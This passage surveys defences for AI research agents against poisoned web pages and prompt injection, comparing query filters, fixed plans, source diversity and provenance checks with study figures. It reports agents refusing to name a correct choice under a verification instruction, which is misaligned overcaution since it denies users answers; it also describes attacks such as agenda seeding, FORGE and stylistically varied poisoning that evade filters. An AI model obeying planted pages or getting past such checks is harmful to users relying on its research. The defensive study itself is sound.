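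PRISM falls slightly with each planted claim that drops out of a report, but the top pick changes only if the ranking shifts enough to put another option first. Anchoring could therefore have made the invented metric less prominent in Luo and colleagues' reports without changing the top pick.

Neither group tested its defence against the other's attack, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. The reminder would probably do little against agenda seeding, since looking up the metric is a sensible way to answer the question. The filter might do better against KidnapRAG, whose chain of pages led an agent from a question about orchids to a search for a stranger's famous quotation.

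An attacker can also adapt to anchoring. Pan and colleagues warn that planted documents worded like the root question could stay in the results, because their defence protects only the planning step.

### Most removed queries would be harmless

Rare attacks cause the same problem for this filter as for alarms based on term tracing. Let r be the share of follow-up queries that an attacker prompted, t the share of those that the filter removes, and f the share of normal queries that it removes. Then the share of removed queries that an attacker prompted is

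r × t / (r × t + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose an attacker prompted one follow-up query in 100 and the filter performs as it did in the experiment. Of 10,000 follow-up queries, the attacker prompted 100, and the filter removes 39 of them. It also removes about 901 of the 9,900 normal queries. The attacker therefore prompted only about 4% of the 940 queries removed.

The filter looks much better in the experiment itself, where 23% of follow-up queries in the attacked runs named the metric. At that rate, just over half of the queries it removed would be attacker-led, assuming it treated the other queries in those runs like clean ones.

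Wrongly removing queries did no visible harm in the experiment. With the filter on and no attack, the agent still chose the best product every time. But each topic had at most 18 benign pages, and the agent had many ways to reach them. On the open web, a removed query may have been the only one that would have found a particular page.

### Good research also leaves its first question

The tenth of normal queries that a filter removes are the ones furthest from the root question, and some of those will be among the most useful. In the bus example, the agent might read that charging a whole fleet overnight strains the local power supply, and then search for the cost of upgrading a substation. That query has little in common with a question about electric and hydrogen buses, but the answer could decide which option the council can afford.

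Ning and colleagues found in search logs that agents drift most when a question calls for analysis. They measured the distance between a session's first and last queries as 1 minus their cosine similarity. It averaged 0.21 when the agent was looking up facts and 0.28 when it had to compare or reason. Moves to a related aspect of the topic made up 36% of query changes in fact-finding sessions and 48% in analytical ones.

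A filter based on similarity also favours repetition. In the logs, the average similarity between consecutive queries was 0.97 for near-repetitions and 0.55 for moves to a related aspect. This suggests that the filter above would remove moves to a related aspect first, but not how many, because the figures come from a different embedding model and compare neighbouring queries. Near-repetitions were already common in long fact-finding sessions, where they made up 43% of changes by the ninth step. Ning and colleagues suggest that such repetition may be a sign that a search has stalled.

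Designers of research agents have been trying to make plans more flexible. Li and colleagues argue that an outline written before any reading limits the research to what the model already knows, which is often out of date. An outline written after one broad search similarly limits it to what that search found. Their agent therefore alternates between searching and revising its outline.

*ScaffoldAgent* (June 2026) tested a similar design with agents running on Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2. When the agent could not revise its outline in light of new evidence, report quality fell by about 5 points, to 43 on a 100-point version of RACE. The arguments were weaker, but citation accuracy fell only slightly, and the sources still supported the sentences that cited them.

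The gain Pan and colleagues found from anchoring is consistent with this, because their agent could still change its plan after reading, as long as the new questions served the original one.

### Fixing the plan before reading

The strictest way to keep an agent on the original question is to make it plan before it reads anything and then hold the plan fixed. Security researchers developed this approach to stop prompt injection. One example is CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues that *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and only extracts values for the program, such as a date or a name, so a poisoned page can change a value but can't add a step. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value with where it came from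 and who may see it, and checks these labels before each action.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to email today's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending one email to one address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't make the assistant do anything else, but it can change the text of the email.

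That prevents the worst outcomes for an email assistant. But a research agent mostly searches, reads and writes, so the danger is in what it looks for and what it concludes. Luo and colleagues therefore argue that designs like CaMeL can protect actions with side effects, such as sending the finished report to someone, but not the direction of the research.

In a design like CaMeL, searching is a step in the program, but the words of a follow-up query can come from a web page. In the Hawaii example, the program would search for the sixth governor, extract a name, and search for that person's party. If the operator forbids queries that contain text from web pages, the agent can't make the second search, but if the operator allows them, a poisoned page can supply a different name. Likewise, an agent that planned to "find out which measures reviewers use and look up each one" would look up the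 invented metric without departing from its plan.

*Trident* (2026) describes the same dilemma for an agent that must read an email to learn which actions to take. If the raw text shapes the plan, an attacker can take control of it, but the agent can't do the task without the text. The paper proposes a narrow channel that limits how much untrusted text can influence the agent.

Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that agents often have to change their plans even when nobody is attacking them. If a billing service moves to a new address, an agent with a fixed plan may keep calling the old one. The plan could include alternatives for foreseeable problems, but an attacker might then influence which alternative the agent takes. Tests can understate how much a fixed plan limits an agent. Only six of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a popular test of prompt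 injection defences, require the agent to change its plan or permissions.

Xiang and colleagues see the central problem as telling harmless changes of plan from malicious ones. They suggest that a language model could judge each proposed change without seeing the web text behind it, which would protect the judge from hidden instructions. But a proposal to "compare the power stations on load stability" would look reasonable without information about where the idea came from.

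A more limited option is to set only the criteria in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a product recommender in which a model reads each review separately and rates the product on fixed categories, such as price and ease of use. The system then combines the ratings. If the user or the model chose the categories before the agent read anything, an invented metric could not enter the ranking. But a newcomer to the subject may not know which categories matter, and a model asked to propose them may miss a recent one.

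Luo and colleagues did not test fixed criteria against agenda seeding. An agent could also rank by its original criteria and list any new ones separately, with their sources, for the user to consider. This would make it harder for a planted criterion to change the verdict, but the agent could still spend many of its searches on that criterion.

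## Whether reading more varied sources helps

Anchoring limits where an agent searches. Another defence is to stop any single source from dominating what those searches return, usually by having the agent read a more diverse set of pages. "Diverse" can mean four different things here, and an attacker can imitate some of them cheaply:

| Kind of diversity | What the agent does | What an attacker needs |
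|---|---|---|
| More pages | Reads 20 pages instead of five | More planted pages |
| Less similar pages | Skips pages that resemble ones it already has | Planted pages in different styles |
| More publishers | Gives each site one vote | More domain names |
| Independent search routes | Finds pages in ways that don't fail together | Pages that rank well on every route |

Although Ye and colleagues wrote all six of their product pages from one product description, the set would give an agent more to read, in more styles and apparently from more publishers.

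### More pages

Reading more pages helps even when the planted pages are accurate, because the planted pages become a smaller share of what the agent reads. In the bus example, the steered agent read nine pages favouring hydrogen and one favouring electric. If it read ten more pages from a balanced search, the totals would be 14 for hydrogen and 6 for electric, and the distance from a clean run would fall from 0.4 to 0.2.

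Pan and colleagues compared several defences against FORGE, including retrieving more documents. Retrieving 20 documents cut the PRISM score from 38.5% to 23.9%. But paraphrasing the query did about as well without adding any documents, perhaps because the planted documents closely matched the wording of the topic. Filtering out text with high perplexity helped less, perhaps because the researchers had told the model that wrote the planted documents to avoid the odd phrasing such filters detect.

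In another of their comparisons, genuine pages gave some protection against a single planted document but very little against a full set of five. In one version of the attack, the agent read from a document store where the planted documents had no competition. In the other, they had to displace real web results. With one planted document, the average score was 17.9% without competition and 12.6% with it. With five, the scores were 28.0% and 26.4%.

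*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) reports similar dilution in a system that searches once and answers with Llama3-8B. With five poisoned documents in the collection, the attack worked best when the model read three to five documents. The attack weakened as the model read more, but was still strong when it read ten.

Reading more sources does not dilute an attack if the attacker can add a result to every search. The extra pages also have to address what the attacker planted. In the agenda seeding experiment by Luo and colleagues, increasing the number of benign pages on a topic from six to 18 stopped ordinary GEO completely but prevented fewer than half of the agenda seeding successes. The additional pages could contradict the claim that the attacker's product was the best, but none of them mentioned the measure the attacker had invented.

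### Less similar pages

Ten copies of one press release add little to an agent's reading, so some search systems penalise pages that resemble those already chosen. A standard method is maximal marginal relevance. If S is the set of pages chosen so far and Q is the query, the method next picks the page d with the highest value of

λ × sim(d, Q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s), over all s in S

Here sim measures similarity, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts against novelty.

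Suppose a system has room for three pages and uses λ = 0.7. Three genuine reviews have relevance 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86, and a similarity of 0.9 to one another. An attacker has planted two pages with relevance 0.80 and a similarity of 0.3 to the reviews. Ranking by relevance alone would select only the three reviews.

With maximal marginal relevance, the system picks the best review first. The next review then scores 0.7 × 0.88 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.35, while a planted page scores 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.47 and takes second place. If the attacker's second page is nearly a copy of the planted page already chosen, with a similarity of 0.95, its score drops to 0.28 and a genuine review takes third place. If it has a similarity of only 0.3 to everything chosen so far, it also scores 0.47, and the attacker gets two of the three places.

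Maximal marginal relevance therefore works well against copies but helps an attacker who varies the style or type of site. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of variation against TrustRAG, a defence that groups similar passages and uses a language model to help decide which to discard. Like maximal marginal relevance, TrustRAG treats similarity as a reason to drop a passage.

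The researchers planted five passages for each of 100 HotpotQA questions and used models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. An older attack, whose passages tended to resemble one another, got the attacker's answer past the TrustRAG filter in 2.3% of cases on average. When the researchers gave each passage its own style and line of argument, and used one passage to cast doubt on the evidence for the right answer, the rate rose to 29%. Their attack succeeded in 91% of cases with no defence, so the filter still stopped most of these attacks.

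Chen and colleagues explained part of the rise with a further test using Qwen2.5-7B, in which they compared sets of passages with and without a limit on shared wording. The limit raised the share of poisoned passages that survived filtering from 43% to 91%, and the attack's success rate against two such defences from 26.5% to 43.6%. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93–95% of cases either way, so varying the wording helped passages get past the filter but didn't make them more persuasive.

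### More publishers

An agent could instead limit how much any one publisher can contribute. The best-developed version of this idea works on passages and is called isolate-then-aggregate. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced a system of this kind named RobustRAG. In its keyword version:

1. The language model answers the question once for each passage, seeing only that passage, and says so if the passage doesn't help.
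2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one.
3. It discards rare keywords, and the model writes its final answer from the rest without seeing the passages again.

With ten useful passages and the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers to reach the final step. An attacker can therefore get a new name into that step with two poisoned passages that agree, but not with one, however persuasive it is.

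For multiple-choice questions, the system just takes a vote, and its guarantee is easy to state. Suppose an attacker plants b pages, and among the genuine pages that remain, the leading answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂. The leading answer is certain to win if

V₁ − V₂ > b

Planted pages do double damage because they add votes for one side and can also push the other side's pages out of the results. Suppose an agent retrieves ten pages, of which seven recommend product A and three recommend product B. The seller of B then adds sites that each displace a page recommending A:

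| Planted sites | Votes for A | Votes for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 | A wins |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | A wins |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | B wins |

Three cheap websites reverse a clear majority. Even if the agent discovered that one company ran all three and counted them as one vote, the result would be a four-to-four tie, because the three genuine pages the sites displaced would still be missing.

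Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten web passages, one of them malicious, using Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They proved that the system would answer 69–71% of multiple-choice questions correctly whatever the malicious passage contained. For questions with short written answers, the figure was 26–38%. It fell to zero when half the passages were malicious.

Isolation lowers quality more on longer answers. When Mistral wrote short biographies with no attack, quality fell from 78 out of 100 to between 63 and 71, depending on the version of RobustRAG. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) reduces this loss by using the separate answers only to decide which pages to trust. It checks every pair of answers for contradictions, finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another, and gives the full text of those pages to the model. If two sets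 are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. With GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, biographies scored 80 without an attack, compared with 81 for an undefended system. When the top-ranked page contained a prompt injection, the defended system scored 78 and the undefended one 66.

The guarantee holds only if at most a fifth of the pages are malicious, or just under half if the system detects contradictions perfectly. It also assumes that a malicious page leads to an answer that contradicts the genuine ones. An attacker's accurate page about hydrogen refuelling wouldn't contradict them, so a council's agent would keep it and any number of similar pages. The system's preference for higher-ranked pages would also favour a popular forum thread that an attacker had edited.

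Luo and colleagues point out that these guarantees cover only a single round of retrieval, which is a further problem for research agents. A vote can protect the answer drawn from a given set of pages without protecting how the agent chose those pages. Strict isolation can also prevent an agent from answering ordinary questions that require combining passages. In the Hawaii example, one passage named the governor and another gave her party, and answering the question required both.

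Isolation might help against agenda seeding, though, which works by changing how an agent weighs the other pages it has read. An agent that judged each page separately couldn't apply a malicious page's invented measure to the benign pages. Luo and colleagues did not test such a system as a defence.

### Independent search routes

Two search routes are independent if an attacker's success on one barely changes their chance of success on the other. The benefit of using both depends on how the agent combines the results. Suppose a planted page has a 30% chance of appearing on each of two independent routes. If the agent merges the results, its chance of meeting the page rises to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, although the planted page will compete with more pages. If the agent keeps only pages that appear on both routes, the chance falls to 0.3² = 9%, but the agent also loses every genuine page that only one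 route finds.

Experiments have mostly combined ranking methods rather than search engines. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested hybrid retrieval, which ranks documents by both keywords and similarity in meaning. Attacks tuned only to meaning succeeded 38% of the time against a system that ranked by meaning alone, and never against the hybrid system. Attacks tuned to both methods succeeded against the hybrid system 20–44% of the time, so at the top of that range it was no safer than ranking by meaning alone.

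An attacker may not need to tune a document much, because one that repeats the words of a query tends to match it in meaning as well. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), five documents aimed at each query cut the quality of hybrid search results on a collection of scientific claims from 0.465 to 0.183, where 1 is a perfect ranking. These documents made up less than 0.15% of the collection. The study measured which documents the search returned, not whether a model treated them as true.

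A search method can also look safe because it finds very little. In *RAGuard* (2026), poisoning succeeded for 10.1% of questions when the system searched by meaning and for none when it searched by keyword. But the keyword search put the right document in its top five for only 7% of questions, compared with 26% when searching by meaning.

All three studies ranked documents from fixed collections. Real search engines also differ in which sites they cover and how they filter spam, so using two of them might give more protection than these results suggest. A second search engine would not help when the agent searches for a term the attacker invented, such as the Transient Load Stability Index, because it could return only the attacker's pages.

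Changing the query may therefore matter more than changing the search engine. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* assumes that an attacker's pages appear for the main query and closely related follow-ups, while other queries return only clean results. Under that assumption, rewording "electric or hydrogen buses" would help little, but searching for a neighbouring town's transport accounts might avoid the attacker's pages altogether. Agents' consecutive queries tend to stay close in meaning, so they seldom change topic like this without a reason.

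### Asking for several independent sources

The simplest way to get more varied evidence is to ask the agent for it. Luo and colleagues tested an instruction they call verification prompting against agenda seeding. They told the agent to cross-check its sources, to distrust measures and rankings reported only by a few sources or by promotional ones, and to base its conclusions only on claims that several independent sources supported.

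The figures below, from November 2026, cover 160 runs in each condition with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Result | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs that chose the attacker's product | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| Attacked runs that chose the best product | 73.1% | 66.2% |
| Attacked runs that searched for the invented measure | 75.6% | 56.9% |
| Clean runs that chose the best product | 100% | 86.2% |

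This was the only one of their defences that greatly reduced the attack's success, and it added only 3% to the text the agent processed in a clean run. It also worked with Kimi K3, reducing the runs in which the attacker's product was the top pick from six of 20 to none. But the agent became overcautious, declining to name a top pick in 12.5% of clean runs and 22.5% of attacked runs. The refusals in clean runs account for nearly all the correct answers it lost.

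Luo and colleagues conclude that the instruction works mainly by making the agent draw fewer conclusions, not better ones. That is mostly right, but the choices the agent still made under attack also improved. It chose the best product in about 85% of the 124 attacked runs that ended in a choice, compared with 73% without the instruction, when almost every run ended in a choice. The agent may have judged the evidence better, or it may have declined to choose in the hardest cases.

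The instruction reduced accuracy in clean runs mainly for the model with the least to gain from it. Without the instruction, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose the attacker's product in only 5% of attacked runs, but with it, the model named the best product in just 76% of clean runs. Qwen3.8-Flash had chosen the attacker's product in 35% of attacked runs, and its accuracy in clean runs fell only to about 96%. An operator would need to test the instruction on its own model before using it.

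Whether a refusal to choose counts as a failure depends on the user. A council might prefer "the evidence doesn't settle this" to a confident recommendation based on an invented measure. But in the clean runs the evidence did settle it, so a refusal would have denied the user a correct answer for no benefit. The instruction also leaves the agent to judge which sources are independent, and attackers can exploit this by fabricating corroboration.

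### One planted page or a coordinated group

Reading varied sources is a reasonable defence against one planted page. When one of ten passages was malicious, RobustRAG held the success rate of real attacks to 15% or less, compared with 37–100% for an undefended system.

The same kind of defence can fail completely when an attacker plants several passages. Chen and colleagues planted five passages per question in a system that retrieved only five, so the attacker could fill every place. On the HotpotQA questions, their attack succeeded in 61–76% of cases against RobustRAG. Against ReliabilityRAG it succeeded in 91–93%, about the same as with no defence. These results don't contradict either defence's guarantee, which assumes that most of the evidence is genuine.

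Attackers also gain from planting more passages and giving them different roles. Across all the systems Chen and colleagues tested, defended and undefended, the attack success rate rose from 53% with two planted passages to 65% with five. For every number of passages, the rate was about seven points higher when the attacker used one passage to question the evidence for the right answer instead of using them all to support the wrong one. A reader could mistake such a set for a genuine debate that favours the attacker's answer.

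An attacker would find it very difficult to fill every result for a popular question on the open web, but much easier to fill the results for a narrow follow-up query, and research agents write many of those. In the larger agenda seeding collection, the attacker controlled three of the 21 pages about power stations, or 14%, which is within ReliabilityRAG's limit of one fifth, but controlled every page about the invented measure. An agent that checked only the overall mix of its sources would find that a large majority were genuine, even though the search that decided its recommendation could return only the attacker's pages.

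## Whether provenance checks help

In the agenda seeding experiment, one attacker wrote every page about the invented measure, and nothing in their text revealed this. Provenance is where a page or claim came from, including who published it, when, and what led the agent to it. Checking it could in principle catch a planted page that is fluent, accurate and free of instructions. But each check covers only one part of a page's history, and attackers can often fake that part easily.

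### Who published the page

Search engines faced this problem long before research agents did. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) proposed having experts check a small number of sites by hand, then spreading trust from the good ones along their links. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. This becomes less certain with each further link, so trust fades with distance. Each page also divides its trust among the pages it links to.

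The formula is PageRank with one change. PageRank gives every page a small starting score, while TrustRank gives one only to the sites that passed the check:

trust(p) = α × Σ trust(q)/links(q) + (1 − α) × s(p)

The sum covers every page q that links to page p, links(q) is the number of links on q, and α is a constant such as 0.85. The starting trust s(p) is zero for every unchecked page.

Under this formula, the shop owner's link farm from the earlier example has no trust, however its eleven pages link to one another, because no trusted site links to any of them. But if the shop page gains a single link from a trusted site, the farm's mutual links multiply the incoming trust by 3.6, as they did with PageRank. Gyöngyi and colleagues explain that a spammer can get such a link by posting it on an unmoderated message board, or by publishing something useful, such as a copy of a software manual,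 that good sites link to voluntarily.

In a test on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista, TrustRank filtered spam out of a significant part of the web using fewer than 200 checked sites. It puts honest sites at a disadvantage if no trusted site has linked to them yet.

*AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar score for AI systems that read reports about cyberattacks. These reports rarely link to one another, so a language model compares pairs of documents and infers a citation when the newer one continues the discussion in the older one. PageRank turns these citations into a score, which the system can adjust for the document's age and its authors' record. To answer a question, the system finds twice as many relevant passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

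On a standard set of questions with one to five poisoned documents each, this improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases. The tests on threat reports were much smaller, with five questions and about 300 excerpts. The system answered four questions correctly and declined to answer the fifth, for which it had found only poisoned passages. In another test, an attacker claimed on a blog that a web domain was harmless, then used the domain in an attack. Without the score, the model repeated the blog's claim, but with the score it answered that it didn't know.

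A genuine early warning from an unknown author would also get a low score. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this but did not measure how often it happens. They also assumed that the attacker ignores the score. An attacker who knew about it could write pages that build on one another, as the five FORGE documents already do, and the model might count those links as citations. Accurate planted pages could score even higher, since the model sometimes linked poisoned documents to genuine ones that shared correct facts. Building the citation network takes a few hours. Jia and colleagues describe how an agent could consult the scores at every step but did not test this.

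Another weakness of scoring a whole page or site is that text added by someone else gets the same score. Luo and colleagues point out that these scores use the publisher's identity as a proxy for the content's credibility, and an attacker who edits a trusted page benefits from that identity. The WARP attack needs only a comment on a popular thread.

### How easily an outsider could publish there

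Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, estimated how hard it would be for an attacker to get text onto each site. Two AI models identified the publisher from the page's address and the domain's registration record, and a person decided when the models disagreed. The study rated the barrier as low for social platforms and self-published sites, medium for news organisations and companies with an editorial process, and high for universities and governments. The study's questions were about political parties, whose own websites went in a separate category of primary sources.

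On this scale, a Reddit thread has a low barrier no matter how many sites link to it, so the rating flags the pages that WARP edits. It can also flag imitations. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and Komatsu, 2026) cites an influence campaign called Doppelganger, which created more than 700 fake news sites by copying the designs of real ones. A system that judged only how professional a page looked might trust these sites, but their domain registrations could show that the real outlets don't own them.

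The two studies found large differences between AI search systems. In September 2025, low-barrier sites supplied 30.9% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's citations on American parties and 19.9% on Japanese ones. In May 2026, the figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 12.9% and 17.2%, while GPT-5's were at most 0.1% for both countries. The questions changed between the studies, so the fall for American parties may not mean that Gemini improved. The GPT-5 result fits the Cornell Tech finding that OpenAI Deep Research almost never cited user-generated content.

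The 2026 study also compared the citations with results from Brave, a separate search engine. When the search results contained few primary sources, the answers usually cited few as well. An operator should therefore apply the rating when the agent searches, because the better sources may already be missing by the time it chooses citations. Neither study planted any pages, so they show how exposed each system is but not how often attacks on it would succeed.

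Favouring primary sources would be a mistake in a product comparison. The 2025 study says that such answers should include reviews by others, because official pages may show only the good side. In the bus example, the hydrogen manufacturer's website is the primary source on its own buses, so its accurate but one-sided pages would get the best rating. An engineer's personal blog would get a low rating. An attacker whose own site rates badly could pay for a sponsored article in a trade magazine, which has a medium barrier because it has an editorial process.

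### Removing user-generated content

The simplest publisher check is a blocklist. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested one with Co-STORM on the same 176 questions as its main attack. The list covered Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora. An agent that never receives pages from these sites can't repeat text an attacker has added to them.

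| Average per report | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length in words | 547 | 514 |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

According to the paper's abstract, blocking these sites degrades the reports, but the measured loss is small. The true loss could be larger, because the quality score mainly reflects how well the language model writes, and the diversity measure doesn't fully capture what is distinctive about first-hand accounts. Co-STORM also ran no extra searches to replace the sources it lost.

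The loss probably depends on the topic. Someone trying to cancel a Comcast contract may get the most useful advice from people who have done it, and agents also returned to the same forum pages most often on this topic. For weight-loss supplements, agents seldom found the same forum page twice, so blocking would lose little useful advice but also prevent few attacks.

A blocklist adds almost nothing to the cost of a run, but an attacker can get around it by posting on a forum that isn't on the list or by publishing a separate website. A blocklist also does not protect against agenda seeding or FORGE, which use the attacker's own pages.

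### What led the agent to the page

Publisher checks treat a page the same way however the agent found it. Luo and colleagues designed a defence called provenance tagging that looks at the search instead. It works as follows:

1. The agent writes a follow-up query, and the software looks in it for a named concept, meaning an abbreviation or a capitalised phrase of several words.
2. The software counts how many sites, among the pages the agent has read so far, mention that concept.
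3. If only one site does, the software tags the query as coming from a single source.
4. Any page that the agent first finds through a tagged query carries a label saying so.
5. When the agent takes notes and writes its report, its instructions tell it not to let a criterion or claim decide the conclusion if only labelled pages support it.

A search for a concept will return pages that mention it, so an agent finding ten such pages doesn't show that the concept matters.

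Luo and colleagues tested tagging on the same 160 agenda seeding attacks as their other defences, with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Tagging reduced the share of runs in which the attacker's product was the top pick from 20.0% to 15.0%, or eight fewer runs. It caused no new failures, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008). With Kimi K3, the attack succeeded in five of 20 runs with tagging and six without it.

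With the defence in place and no attack, the agent still chose the best product in every run and processed only about 1% more text. Telling the agent to verify its sources instead stopped more attacks but made it less accurate when there was no attack.

Tagging had a small effect mainly because it seldom triggered. It triggered in 34 of the attacked runs (21.2%). If the overall success rate of a fifth applied to those runs, the attack would have succeeded in about seven of them without tagging. Tagging prevented eight successes, so it may have stopped nearly all the attacks it had a chance to stop. In many other runs, the agent had probably seen the measure on two of the attacker's sites before searching for it, as in the power station example.

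An attacker can create this situation deliberately by replacing the explainer with a second seed page on another site. Tagging reduced the success rate of that attack only from 18.8% (30 runs) to 17.5% (28 runs). An attacker might not need the second site. The software looks for abbreviations and capitalised phrases, so a seed page that described its measure in ordinary lower-case words might escape the check, although Luo and colleagues did not test this.

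Tagging could also do more harm outside product comparisons. In the Hawaii example, the software would tag the search for the governor's name and label the page that contains the right answer, and the agent might then not rely on that page. The false tagging rate of 3.8% comes from shopping questions, which rarely require a chain of lookups like this.

### Whether the sources are independent

The second seed page worked because the software counted sites without checking whether they were independent. Copying caused similar problems before language models. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2009) cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second United Airlines bankruptcy.

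*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presents a method for inferring copying between sources from the facts they state. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct fact, because there are usually many ways to be wrong, while two sources that are both right may each have looked the fact up.

Suppose that an independent source gets a fact wrong with probability ε, that each fact has n possible wrong values, and that a copier copies a share c of its facts. Their formula then amounts to multiplying the prior odds of copying by one factor for each fact that both sources state:

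same correct value: (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε)

same wrong value: (cn + ε − cε) / ε

different values: 1 − c

With ε = 0.2, n = 10 and c = 0.8, a shared correct value multiplies the odds by 1.2 and a shared mistake multiplies them by about 40. Differing values divide the odds by five.

In the paper's example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another is wrong about three, and two more sources copied from it, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for those three researchers. The source that was copied and its closest copy share two correct values and three mistakes. If the prior odds of copying are 1 to 4, these shared values raise them to about 23,000 to 1. The fully correct source and the remaining source share three correct values and differ on two, so the chance that one copied the other is only 2%.

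The calculation requires knowing which values are wrong, but voting can't identify them until the copies have been discounted. The method therefore alternates between estimating the true values and estimating the copying. In the example, ignoring the copies corrects two of the three errors, and giving more weight to accurate sources corrects the third.

One snapshot of the data doesn't show which source copied from the other, but accuracy can provide a clue. If the facts two sources share are much more or less accurate than one source's facts overall, that source is more likely to be the copier. Publication dates help too, since a source can't copy a fact from a page that didn't exist yet.

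Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava report that the method greatly improved accuracy on artificial and real data. They returned to the problem in *Data Fusion* (2013). But their method suits tables of facts, such as lists of books and authors, where many sources cover the same items. In *VERA* (2016), Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude that no single method of this kind works for all information on the open web.

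Planted pages are a particularly hard case because accurate pages share no mistakes. If two of the six product pages in Ye and colleagues' experiment agreed on ten specifications, the method would probably accept those specifications as correct, because no other page contradicts them. The odds of copying would then be only about 1.5 to 1. Two honest reviewers who took their figures from the manufacturer would get the same odds, even if each had tested the product separately.

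An attacker whose pages share mistakes can offset them by adding harmless disagreements between the pages. With the values above, three differences more than cancel one shared mistake. A forum post that gives a slightly different weight and price would also look more natural.

#### Common owners and first appearance

After the second seed page defeated their defence, Luo and colleagues suggested looking for stronger evidence of independence, such as links between publishers, the history of each page and when a concept first appeared. They have not tested any of these.

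Registration records and server addresses are easy to look up. Gyöngyi and colleagues treat thousands of site names at a single server address as an obvious sign of spam. That evidence is weaker today, because unrelated small sites often share an address through the same hosting company. Many domain owners hide their names from the public register, for good reasons as well as bad. A match can reveal that two sites belong together, but the lack of one doesn't show that they are independent. An attacker who registers each domain privately and uses different hosts can still appear to be several sources, which would also inflate any count of effective sources that groups sites by owner.

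Checking when a term or claim first appeared would help against a hastily built attack. If three new domains began discussing TLSI in the same month, and no older page mentions it, the agent has good reason not to rank products by it. A laboratory's genuine new test can look similar, though, because several trade sites may report it in the same week. The check also needs a date from someone other than the publisher, such as a search engine's record of when it first found the page. A patient attacker can publish months in advance. Being first can even help the attacker, as with the blog that declared a domain harmless before anyone else had written about it.

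### Whether the agent saw what people see

Some pages change after the agent reads them, and sites that use cloaking show the agent different text than they show other visitors. Several kinds of records can reveal these differences.

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article, so software can check how long a sentence has been there. An agent could ignore additions from the past month, which would filter out newly planted sentences but also recent news and corrections. An attacker could get past this filter by waiting a month. The false articles about Russian history on Chinese Wikipedia would have passed it for most of the decade they stayed up.

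Most websites publish no edit history, but web archives keep dated copies of many pages. Small or new pages are the most likely to be missing. A cloaking site can also recognise an archive's software and show it the harmless version. A copy that the agent saves when it reads the page is more useful for checking a report. It takes little space to store, and if a claim isn't on the live page, readers can check the copy to see whether the agent invented it, provided they trust whoever kept the copy.

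A saved copy doesn't show whether the site served everyone the same text. To check this, Luo and colleagues propose fetching each cited page again from an independent location and comparing the two versions. The second request should come from a different network and look like an ordinary browser, or the site may recognise it. The same comparison could expose a dishonest crawling service that alters pages before they reach the agent.

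Honest pages also differ between visits. News sites update their articles, shops change prices by country, and adverts rotate. A better test would send both kinds of request several times at the same moment and look for text that only the agent receives. Gemini Deep Research cited about 29 pages per report in the Cornell Tech experiment, so requesting each cited page just once more would add about 29 fetches per report. Checking only cited pages would also miss a seed page that shaped the agent's searches but never appeared in its report.

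Luo and colleagues have not tested refetching, so its false alarm rate is unknown. Refetching would make cloaking riskier, but an attacker can show the planted text to everyone instead. WARP, FORGE and agenda seeding all work without cloaking.

### What a signature proves

Content credentials are signed records of who made a file and how they edited it. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and is used mainly for images, video and audio. The publisher's software calculates a short fingerprint of the content, then uses a secret key to sign the fingerprint along with statements about the content's origin. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone changes the content, the fingerprint no longer matches.

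A valid signature proves that the holder of the key signed exactly this content and the accompanying statements about its origin. It also identifies the signer if a trusted organisation has checked who holds the key. It doesn't prove that the content is true or balanced, or that the statements about its origin are true. It also doesn't prove when the publisher signed, unless an independent service has added its own signed timestamp.

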